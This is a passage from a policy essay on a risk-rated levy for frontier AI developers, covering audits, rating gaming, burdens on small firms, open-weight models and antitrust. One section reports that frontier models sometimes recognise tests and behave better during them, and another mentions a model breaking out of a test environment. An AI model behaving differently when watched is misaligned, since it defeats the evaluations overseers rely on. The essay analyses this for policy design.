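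The Gujarat results support Weil's criticism of developers hiring their own verifiers, but not the claim that only an insurer will be honest. The Gujarat auditors had no capital at risk, yet they became far more accurate once someone other than the firms they audited assigned them, paid them and checked their work. A regulator could check verifiers in the same way without having more expertise than they do, since it only needs a competent second team to repeat a sample of their tests.

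Engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, but only some checks on an AI developer can be repeated. A second team could repeat an attempted break-in or a test of a model's safeguards, though it could not remeasure an auditor's impression of a company's safety culture. A levy that relied on private verifiers should therefore base most of the modifier on results that someone else can reproduce.

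The size of an insurer's policy limits its incentive to check a developer's safety practice. In the earlier example, A has a 0.4% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster each year and B has a 1% chance. An insurer that sold B $500 million of cover at A's price would undercharge by 0.6% of $500 million, or $3 million a year. B's extra risk, however, adds $60 million a year to society's expected losses. The insurer might pay for a level 2 audit to avoid undercharging by $3 million, but it would have little reason to pay for the continuous inspection that $60 million in extra expected losses would justify.

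Weil accepts this limit. For the most extreme risks, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, because it could not pay the claims. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums do not reflect. But it would be hard to prove that a risk estimate of 0.4% was false when no disaster had occurred.

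Weil argues more convincingly that precautions against ordinary losses often reduce catastrophic risk too. Stronger security, for example, protects against both minor and disastrous thefts. Insurers may therefore be good judges of precautions whose failures often cause small losses. For precautions that matter only in a disaster, the evidence for using independently assigned auditors is stronger, and a levy could pay for them without waiting for an insurance market to develop.

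### Does passing an audit mean lower risk?

Gujarat's auditors had a big advantage over anyone who rates AI developers because they measured pollution, the harm the government wanted to reduce. An AI auditor mostly measures precautions and has to assume that they work.

In one of Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions, level 2 auditors find that a developer followed its own procedure for approving a release. A developer could do that and still approve a dangerous model. At level 3, auditors could still miss unknown weaknesses in the best methods for making AI systems behave as intended. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for auditing frontier AI.

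A hypothetical discount shows how much this matters. Suppose a precaution would reduce a developer's expected harm by $50 million a year if it works. The regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer really follows it and a 40% chance that it works. The fair discount is

0.7 × 0.4 × $50 million = $14 million

A perfect audit would show whether the developer follows the precaution. The discount would then be $20 million if it does and zero if it doesn't. Even without a better audit, research that established whether the precaution works would change the discount to $35 million if it works and zero if it doesn't. In this example, the regulator has more to learn about whether the precaution works than about whether the developer follows it.

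Auditors can do some of that research themselves. At level 2 they can attack a model with its safeguards removed, then attack it again with them restored. If the attacks succeed 40% of the time without the safeguards and 2% with them, the auditors have measured how much the safeguards help against that kind of attack. They would still have to estimate how often a successful attack leads to serious harm. Nobody can run the same test on a safety committee or a company's culture, so discounts for good management would depend on expert judgment for much longer.

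## How could developers game the rating?

Developers could lower their charge without lowering their risk, as firms have done under many other rating systems. Developer B could save its $36 million a year just by appearing as safe as Developer A. How it did so would depend on what the regulator measured.

### Hiding incidents

Experience rating gives an employer a reason to prevent injuries, but also a reason not to report them. In the earlier workers' compensation example, an extra $10,000 claim cost the employer about $12,500 in premiums. That employer could save money by paying the injured worker's wages itself instead of reporting the injury.

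The Institute for Work & Health (2021) worked with a consulting firm to survey 699 people in British Columbia who had suffered a work-related injury or illness in the previous three years. It estimated that employers tried to suppress claims in 3.7% to 13% of cases, and thought the lower end more likely. The low figure covers people who lost at least two days of work and did not claim because they feared trouble or their employer pressured them. The high figure covers everyone whose employer threatened them or asked them not to report lost time, including some who claimed anyway.

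More than half of the workers who lost two or more days to an injury never claimed, usually because they didn't know they could or thought it wasn't worth the trouble. The survey had no comparison group of employers paying flat premiums, so it cannot show that experience rating caused employers to suppress claims. But money does seem to matter, since 41% of the employers that workers accused of suppression paid bonuses for accident-free work, compared with 6% of the others.

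Paul Petrie, a former vice-chair of the province's workers' compensation appeal tribunal, blames experience rating for suppression and wants to end the rating system, according to The Safety Mag's *‘Moral crisis’*. Suppression is illegal there, but Petrie concluded that enforcement is "virtually non-existent" (MacLeod, 2025). People interviewed for *Healthcare financing and social protection policies for migrant workers in Malaysia* described employers who sent injured workers home rather than report accidents, partly to avoid higher premiums and partly to avoid safety inspectors.

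Concealed AI incidents would be harder for a regulator to detect than concealed workplace injuries, because an injured worker knows about the injury, whereas a developer may be the only one who knows that its model broke out of a test environment. Suppose a developer has a standard charge of $40 million, and reporting such an incident would raise its modifier by 0.2. Reporting would then cost it $8 million. If the regulator finds one in ten concealed incidents, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $80 million to make reporting cheaper on average. New York's fines for failing to report, at most $3 million each, would be too small even if the state found every concealed incident.

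The regulator can also charge developers less if they report honestly. If a developer that reported promptly and fixed the fault paid only a quarter of the surcharge, or $2 million, a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough. But a developer with a poor record would then pay little more than one with a good record. This matters less for AI than for workplace injuries, because an AI levy would have to rely mostly on practice rating anyway.

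Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the safety tax credit, takes a similar approach to developers' disclosures about automated AI research. Under its plan for federal regulation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the government would never penalize a truthful disclosure by itself, but would penalize knowingly false statements and missing records.

Lenient treatment of reported incidents does not help if the developer never looks for them. Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. A developer that skipped monitoring would save that money and have less to report. A levy should therefore charge enough extra for unmonitored activity that skipping monitoring never saves the developer money.

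### Looking good on the day

The investment bank Lehman Brothers temporarily moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008, before it collapsed that September, according to its court-appointed bankruptcy examiner. This made it look less indebted on the reporting date than it had been a few days earlier. The standard remedy is to use an average over the whole period. The FDIC, for example, uses daily averages to calculate the base on which larger banks pay premiums.

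A developer could do something similar by tightening its safeguards only during inspections. Suppose the safeguards fail against 2% of attacks during a two-week inspection and 20% for the rest of the year. The inspectors would record 2%, but the yearly average would be about 19%. To calculate that average, they would need logs that the developer could not edit.

Volkswagen went further and automated the deception. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company's diesel cars contained software that switched on the full pollution controls only when it detected a laboratory emissions test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The European Union began requiring road tests in 2017. Because traffic and weather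 make road results less consistent, the EU at first let new models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

AI models can produce the same effect without anyone intending it. Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that frontier models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and that some behave better when they do. This could cause the rating to rank developers in the wrong order. Suppose developer A's model behaves dangerously in 2% of realistic situations and never recognizes a test. Developer B's model behaves dangerously in 5%, but it recognizes 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those. A's model then fails 2% of the tests and B's fails only 1%, so B gets the better rating even though its model behaves dangerously more than twice as often in realistic situations.

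If inspectors knew that B's model recognized 80% of the tests, they could divide its 1% score by the remaining 20% to get the true figure of 5%. But they would have to know the share quite precisely. If it were really 90%, the same score would mean the model was dangerous 10% of the time. It would be safer to build tests from records of real use, since these are harder to recognize as tests, and to check a sample of the model's actual work.

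Developers can also tune a model to a test they know about, or keep trying until it passes. Elon Musk's company xAI said it would release a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, so the newer model did worse but still passed. The model card doesn't show that xAI aimed for the limit, and the company says it trained the model to be more honest.

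With 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. A model with a true rate of 51% would have a 26% chance of passing. If a developer tested five slightly different versions, and their errors were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one passed. A regulator can prevent this by running the test itself, or by requiring developers to report every attempt and using the average score.

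### Writing easier rules

A levy that rewarded developers for keeping their own safety promises would favour those that promised less. Suppose developer A promises ten safeguards and delivers nine, while developer B promises three and delivers them all. B would be rated better for keeping its promises, even though A has three times as many safeguards.

Developers have already shown how easily they can revise such promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, implied that the company would pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the version released in February 2026 dropped this pledge. It also turned a commitment to stronger security, meant to stop governments from stealing models, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular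 risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic (2026) argued that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave the company the option to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

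A developer can also keep the wording and reinterpret it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several disputes of this kind:

- In August 2025, xAI released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, a week after setting its 50% limit. It said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
- In February 2026, OpenAI released a model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity without all the safeguards that critics thought this rating required. It replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous.
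- The same month, Google released an upgraded reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. It said its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that extra evaluations had confirmed the upgrade was safe.

Gallagher also reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply with California's law, so its more detailed promises remained voluntary. New York's fines give developers the same reason to promise less.

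Developers sometimes revise their policies for reasons other than evading scrutiny. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a rigid promise can commit a company to measures that turn out to harm safety. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the old policy might have forced Anthropic to pause if they had them. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

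A levy would create a milder version of that pressure. In the earlier example, crossing a warning threshold cost a developer $16 million, much less than a frontier developer would lose by stopping work. Developers might therefore admit to a dangerous ability more readily under a levy than under a rule that required them to pause. Some have admitted to such abilities even when the cost was high. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. In September it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its framework.

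The obvious countermeasure is for the regulator to rate every developer against the same standard, whatever each has promised. ARI would also bar any change to the minimum standard that reduces public protection, and would let the government raise the standard when a developer shows that a stronger measure is feasible. Raising the standard this way creates a problem that economists call the ratchet effect. A developer that earns a discount by inventing a better safeguard loses it once the safeguard becomes compulsory, so it may prefer not to reveal what it can do. The regulator could let the inventor keep the discount for a few years after the standard rises, but it would then be charging two equally safe developers different amounts during that time.

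### Moving the activity

US banks changed how they borrowed after the FDIC widened its exposure base in 2011. AI developers could similarly change what they train, where they train it and under whose name.

A size threshold gives developers a reason to keep each training run just below it. Suppose the 2% levy covers only training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that spent $1.5 billion on three runs of 0.95 × 10²⁶ operations would pay nothing, while one that spent $500 million on a single run slightly above the threshold would owe a standard charge of $10 million. ARI's plan, which is not a levy, covers developers that have both started a run of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in a year. The first developer would fall outside that plan too, because it meets only the spending condition.

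Charging for a developer's total training spending above an annual exempt amount would remove the advantage of splitting a run. If the exempt amount were $100 million, a developer that spent $101 million would face a standard charge on only $1 million, so it would have little reason to stay just below the threshold. The regulator would need to combine the spending of affiliates, as New York does with revenue. It would also have to decide what counts as training, because developers can use computing power in other ways, such as running a finished model for longer on each question.

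Developers could also game the rating by using contractors. Injured Workers Online, a Canadian advocacy site, argues that experience rating encourages employers to give dangerous work to temporary staff. An AI developer could similarly pay a small company to run its riskiest experiments, then use the results. To prevent this, regulators could charge the levy to whoever pays for the work or controls the resulting model.

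A charge on public products would miss models that a developer uses only internally. ARI's plan counts internal use as deployment because a model can become dangerous before any customer sees it. The disadvantage is that the regulator has to watch a lot of ordinary research, including experiments that will never become products.

### Choosing a lenient rater

Before 2008, a bank that had packaged mortgages into a security could ask several credit-rating agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most favourable one. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received that rating in 2006.

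The credit rating agencies also made their rating models available, so banks could adjust a security until it barely qualified for the top rating. A developer could similarly tune its model to a known safety test. The agencies' forecasts of house prices were also badly wrong, so leniency doesn't explain all the rating failures.

Developers can get inflated ratings by shopping around, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors score the same developer, and each makes random errors. On average, the highest score will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high. If an error of one standard deviation changed the levy by $5 million, choosing the most favourable auditor would save the developer about $4 million on average.

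Assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, prevents this. Under ARI, government examiners would initially do all the work. Private verifiers could join later, and eventually the developer would choose one for each type of risk while the government assigned another. A marked difference between the two verifiers' results would trigger a review. If the verifiers that developers chose were consistently more generous, the regulator would have good evidence that they were competing on leniency.

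ARI would also pay private verifiers from a central fund, and would rotate both the verifiers and the government's examiners. Rotation stops inspectors from growing too close to a company, but it also loses what they have learned about it. At Silicon Valley Bank, a change of supervisors contributed to a slow downgrade. Staggering the changes so that some of the old team always remains would reduce that loss.

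### Rules that make gaming harder

Unannounced inspections make it harder for a developer to tighten safeguards only for show, because it has to keep them in place all the time. The inspections also interrupt engineers' work and give outsiders sudden access to systems that thieves want to reach. Inspectors who already work inside the company could make surprise checks with less disruption, but the developer's staff could befriend them more easily.

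Secret tests keep developers from tuning their models to the questions, but only for a while. If a test runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can record the questions, so the regulator has to keep writing new ones. Developers would also object to paying millions of dollars because of a test they had never seen, and a court might agree. One compromise is to announce the subject and scoring method in advance, keep the questions secret and publish them after the rating. The developer would still learn less about what to improve than it would from an open test.

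A regulator could make developers repay past discounts if an incident showed that they had not deserved them. If B passed itself off as A for five years, it would save $180 million. But if only a disaster could expose it, and the chance of one was 1% a year, B's expected repayment in the fifth year would be $1.8 million, less than the $36 million it would save that year. If inspections and smaller incidents gave the regulator a 25% chance of exposing B, the expected repayment would be $45 million, more than B would save by cheating that year.

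B might be unable to repay anything after a disaster. The regulator could solve this by collecting the full charge and returning the discount five years later, but the delay would weaken the incentive. At an interest rate of 8%, a $36 million discount paid in five years is worth about $25 million today. A developer should have to repay its discount only if there is proof that it misled inspectors or abandoned a precaution. If any incident could trigger repayment, a careful developer would have a strong reason to hide one.

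Employees are often the only people who know that a developer is cheating. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At the same rates, an employee whose tip led to an $80 million penalty for concealment would receive at least $8 million, which might persuade them to report even if their company shares could fall in value. Large rewards also attract weak claims that somebody has to investigate, and they may tempt staff to report a problem to the government before telling a colleague who could fix it. The law would need to override contracts that keep staff quiet. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta undermined its reasonable whistleblowing policy by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

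The number of rating bands determines where developers will focus their cheating. With modifiers of 0.6, 1 and 1.5, a developer with a standard charge of $40 million saves $16 million or $20 million by moving up one band. A developer close to a boundary therefore has a strong reason to exaggerate or sue, while one in the middle of a band saves nothing by making a small improvement. If the same range were spread over a 100-point scale, each point would be worth $360,000, which would reward every improvement but be too little to justify a major fraud.

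But a scale that fine implies more precision than inspectors have. If their scores are typically wrong by 10 points, the error alone would change the charge by $3.6 million, and developers could dispute every finding. The regulator could use the fine scale for results that a second team can reproduce, and a few broad bands for matters of judgment, such as the quality of management.

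## Would the levy favour the largest developers?

A levy proportional to training spending would charge large and small developers at the same rate. The audits behind it could burden small developers much more, because part of the cost of an audit is the same whatever the company's size. Ratings could also favour established developers if newcomers had to build up a record before earning a discount. A government could remove most of the audit burden by paying for audits out of the levy, but making the ratings fair to newcomers would be harder.

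### A fixed cost and a proportional charge

Suppose three developers each spend half their revenue on training. The levy is 2% of training spending, all three have a modifier of 1, and each pays $5 million a year for its own audit.

| Revenue | Levy | Levy as share of revenue | Audit as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | 1% | 0.025% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% | 0.5% |
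| $100 million | $1 million | 1% | 5% |

The largest developer would hardly notice the cost of the audit, but the smallest would pay five times as much for its audit as for the levy.

The levy takes the same share of revenue from all three developers only because they spend the same share of their revenue on training. Start-ups often spend their investors' money long before they have many customers. If the smallest developer raised $1 billion and spent it all on training, it would owe $20 million, or 20% of its revenue. A levy of 1% of revenue would reduce that bill to $1 million. But a company that trained a dangerous model and had no sales would then pay no levy, so training spending is the better exposure base for a levy meant to reflect risk.

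### What compliance cost in other industries

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018 and applies to firms of every size. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares EU firms with similar American ones, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms were storing about 26% less data than the American ones. The law raised the cost of using data by an estimated 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and about 14% for the largest fifth. Data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. The study leaves out multinationals, and larger firms may have had lower costs for reasons other than their size.

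The GDPR also helped large suppliers, at least for a while. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring visitor numbers. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest, especially Google and Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher. The effect may have faded because regulators issued few fines that year. The study also had no clean comparison group for the later months.

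Websites may have kept the large suppliers because they seemed legally safer. An AI levy could have the same effect if ratings were public. A bank choosing an AI model might avoid a developer with no rating, so a newcomer could lose customers as well as pay more.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and finds that weekly visits were down by about 5% after three months and 10% after 18 months, with the declines concentrated among the smallest sites. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the research on the GDPR's costs and concludes that the most robust finding is the burden on small firms. It favours a tiered law, like India's, that reserves the heaviest duties for the largest users of data.

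Banking shows a similar pattern. Siems (2025), an economist at the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, matched ten years of surveys of American community banks with the banks' financial reports and sorted the banks into four groups by size. According to ICBA's *CSBS: Community banks pay more for compliance* (2025), the smallest banks spent 11% to 15.5% of their payroll on compliance, compared with 6% to 10% at the largest. Compliance also took up roughly 50% to 64% of consulting spending at the smallest banks and 19% to 30% at the largest. The banks estimated these costs themselves, and they may have hoped that high figures would persuade regulators to ease the rules, which ICBA campaigns for on behalf of community banks.

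Siems and a colleague concluded that regulation behaves more like a fixed cost than a variable one, as Williams reports in the *ABA Banking Journal*. That seems too strong, given an older survey described by Banking Exchange. Compliance took almost 10% of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million of assets and 5% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. The larger banks had at least ten times the assets, so if compliance were a fixed cost, its share of their expenses should have been no more than about a tenth of the share at the smaller banks, but it was about half.

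In both industries, then, small firms carried roughly twice the burden of large ones relative to their size. In the table above, the smallest developer's auditing burden is 200 times the largest's. That is probably an exaggeration, because an auditor would have fewer systems and staff to examine at a small company. But even if the smallest developer's audit cost only $1 million, it would double the levy's total cost to that developer.

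### What AI rules might cost

Estimates for AI are much rougher. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies with advanced models or large computing clusters report to it every quarter. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. At $100 an hour, that would be around $33,000 per company. Trade associations said the estimate was far too low, and one technology executive suggested $570,000 to $815,500. Rinehart adds that government auditors have found some official estimates of this kind to be much too high and others much too low.

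*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) both repeat two estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act: up to 17% of an AI system's cost, and up to €400,000. The 17% figure dates from 2021, before the EU had finished writing the law. Neither estimate is much use for frontier developers. For a company that spends $2 billion on training, €400,000 is about 0.02% of that, while 17% is $340 million, far above expected audit costs.

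The best figures for a levy are therefore still Brundage and colleagues' estimates of $1 million or more to audit a whole company and several million dollars a year for continuous access. A levy would impose this cost in California for the first time, because the state's frontier AI law left out the annual outside audits that an earlier bill would have required, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

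If the levy paid for the audits, the three developers in the table would contribute a total of $211 million and their audits would cost $15 million, or about 7% of that. Most of the levy would come from the largest developer. The smallest developer would still have to prepare documents and answer questions, and a company with 50 employees would find it hard to spare three of them. The regulator could reduce this burden by accepting documents that developers already produce for New York or California.

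### A newcomer without a record

A short record is weak evidence of how dangerous a payer is, so experience rating has to charge newcomers close to the standard rate. Suppose a careful start-up spends $200 million on training, which makes its standard charge $4 million. If it works as safely as developer A, it deserves a modifier of 0.6 and a bill of $2.4 million. Under experience rating it would pay the full $4 million, and would have little financial reason to be careful until its record began to count.

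Practice rating can solve most of this problem, because an inspector can examine a company's security and test its safeguards before the company trains its first large model. A newcomer can't yet show that it keeps its safeguards in place for years. The regulator could give it a provisional modifier of 0.8, inspect it again after a year, and refund the other $800,000 if the safeguards had held up. That would be more lenient than the five-year wait the FDIC imposed on new banks.

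But practice rating could favour large developers in another way. Many safeguards cost about the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose a security team costs $5 million a year and would lower a developer's modifier from 1 to 0.6. A developer with a standard charge of $40 million would cut its levy by $16 million by hiring the team. The start-up would cut its levy by only $1.6 million, so it would not hire one and would keep the higher modifier. Over time, large developers would have the lowest modifiers.

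Whether this is unfair depends on how much harm the start-up could do. If its work carries a tenth of the large developer's risk, the team isn't worth $5 million and the levy gives both companies the right incentive. If the start-up's model is just as dangerous, the exposure base understates the risk. The government could narrow the gap by making safeguards cheaper, for example by paying for security tools that any developer could use.

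The regulator should also not copy its standards from the largest companies. A rule that rewarded developers for having a safety committee and a 24-hour monitoring centre would penalize a small company that got the same results with simpler methods. It would be fairer to rate developers on how often attacks on their systems succeed.

### Captives and the industry mutual

Compulsory insurance raises a competition problem that a levy does not. If a developer could meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer it owns, the largest companies would insure themselves while smaller rivals bought cover on the open market. Trout would therefore bar pure captives.

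The largest developers could save a lot by insuring themselves. A developer that needed $2 billion of cover might pay $120 million to $200 million a year on the open market, at the prices Trout heard from insurers. One of the largest developers could instead put $2 billion into a captive insurer. If that money would have earned four percentage points more elsewhere, the captive would cost $80 million a year in lost returns. A 0.4% yearly chance of losing the whole $2 billion would add an expected loss of $8 million, for a total of $88 million. The developer would pay less because it was wealthy, not because its work was safer, and no outside insurer would inspect it.

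Trout's preferred alternative is a single specialist insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual. This would put large and small developers in the same pool, but it could give established companies power over newcomers. The mutual's members would decide how much a future rival paid, and their inspectors would see its technical secrets. They could keep a newcomer out of the market without refusing it outright, by giving it a high modifier, insisting on safeguards it could not afford, or demanding a large payment into the reserves before it joined.

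Retrospective premiums could be even more dangerous for a small member. If five developers shared a $10 billion loss equally, as reactor owners would, each would owe $2 billion. A company with revenue of $100 million would go bankrupt because of another developer's accident. The mutual would need to divide losses according to each member's training spending. To protect newcomers, the government could also approve the mutual's pricing formula, put independent directors in control and let applicants appeal to an outside body.

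With a levy, the regulator would set the charge and the developers would have no vote. Established companies could still lobby for standards that suited them, but only through a public process in which newcomers could object.

### Which developers should be exempt?

California and New York have tried to spare small companies. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that California's heaviest duties fall on developers that exceed 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. New York originally defined large developers by computing power but switched to the same revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

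In New York, smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. But the law firm Davis Polk points out that the act's penalties, like its assessment, are aimed at large developers. A well-funded laboratory that trained a frontier model and sold nothing would count as small.

The computing threshold by itself excludes most small companies. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations at around $100 million, based on 2024 figures. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will cover more companies. The threshold can also miss capable models. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding in 2024 but was almost certainly below the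 threshold. The paper proposes covering companies instead of models, using a test such as annual spending on AI research and development. This test would cover a small model from a large company, but not a dangerous model from a small company.

Exempting small developers would cost the government very little revenue. Suppose a company spends $50 million training a model for biology, and the model has a 0.2% chance each year of contributing to a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the standard charge would be only $1 million, so the company would need a modifier of 20 to be charged for its full expected harm. The more serious problem with an exemption is that nobody would inspect the company and discover that it was dangerous.

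The government could exempt small developers from the levy but still scrutinise them. It could require every developer above a fairly low spending threshold to register and submit its models to a short test for dangerous abilities. If 20 small companies needed tests costing $500,000 each, the levy could cover the $10 million. Any company whose model showed such abilities would lose its exemption, get a full audit and face a minimum charge based on the harm its model could do, however little it had spent on training.

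### Developers that give their models away

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer can't watch how people use it, block dangerous users or withdraw it after discovering a fault. Users can also retrain it to remove its safeguards.

A rating system that gave credit for monitoring users and fixing faults would automatically give open-weight developers a worse score. That would be justified for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the missing controls make harm more likely, but not for a model too weak to help. Inspectors could allow for this by testing an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, since somebody will probably remove them. If the model still can't do anything dangerous, the lack of monitoring should hardly affect the modifier.

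Open-weight developers could earn discounts for precautions they take before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data or letting a small group of outsiders test the model. They can take few precautions after release, and harm may come years later. A developer that had gone out of business by then would owe no further levy, so the regulator would have to collect the whole charge when the developer published the model.

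The answer depends heavily on the exposure base. Suppose two developers each spend $500 million on training. One sells access to its model and earns $2 billion, while the other gives its model away and earns $100 million from consulting. Under a levy of 1% of revenue, they would pay $20 million and $1 million respectively. Under a levy of 2% of training spending, each would pay $10 million before any modifier. The second levy fits the risk better but could discourage companies from giving models away. Many small companies build their products on free models, and if fewer were available, they would depend more on the largest developers.

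Some of these small companies might owe the levy themselves. According to Davis Polk, New York's computing threshold includes any later training a company applies to an existing model. A start-up that slightly adjusted a downloaded frontier model could be covered if the state counted the original training too. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* suggests ignoring such adjustments unless they use more than 15% of the original computing power. For a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, that much computing would cost over $15 million, which few small companies could afford. A levy could use the same limit and charge a company only for the training it added.

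### Could rivals share an insurer without breaking the law?

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. They are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and are asking for triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the case rests almost entirely on public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety talks between companies would need a narrow government waiver. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work need not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite this exchange as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

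The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking Congress for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). A levy set by law should therefore be fairly safe under antitrust law, because each developer would owe money to the government without agreeing anything with its rivals. Developers could still get into trouble if they agreed on how much of the levy to pass on to customers.

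A mutual would carry more antitrust risk because its members would have to agree on many things. Sharing data about past accidents is ordinary insurance business, but a court might see an agreement to limit competition if members told one another when they planned to release their next models, or charged higher premiums to whoever trained fastest. The partial antitrust exemption for insurers might not cover rules about how quickly members could develop AI. A common safety standard would raise the same question, though requiring members to protect their models from theft would be easier to defend than requiring them to wait six months between releases.

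A safety purpose might not be enough to justify restricting competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one antitrust expert who cites this case as a reason to doubt that courts can weigh safety against lost competition, and another who warns that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

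Most of those experts opposed a special exemption for AI companies but thought that official guidance would help. For example, developers planning a mutual could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes give developers more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests, though he sees different degrees of protection in each.

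Regulators may not be sympathetic to the companies. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration described their request for an exemption as "moat-digging", meaning that they wanted to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A mutual could reduce some of this suspicion by having independent staff write its standards and by keeping each member's technical information from the others. Its founders would still be wise to get a review letter before exchanging any information, whereas a government could introduce a levy without waiting for the courts to decide what rivals may agree.

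## How large must the levy be to matter in a race between developers?

The $36 million gap between A's and B's levies could be enough to get B to do safety work that costs money but doesn't delay a release. It would rarely be enough to get B to release a model later, because a leading developer can earn that much revenue in a few hours. Offsetting weeks of delay would take discounts of hundreds of millions of dollars.

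B gains from a safety step if

cut in levy > direct cost + (months of delay × value of a month)

The value of a month includes the sales B loses while it waits, and any customers or investors who leave for a rival. If B could earn A's modifier by hiring a security team for $5 million, it would come out $31 million ahead. If it instead had to spend $5 million on tests that also delayed its next model by a month, it would gain only if the month was worth less than $31 million.

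Some safety work also pays for itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that bear costs when an AI model misbehaves and will therefore pay more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for a levy.

### What a month is worth

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what delay costs. It was $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about $5.65 billion a month, so $36 million is less than five hours of revenue.

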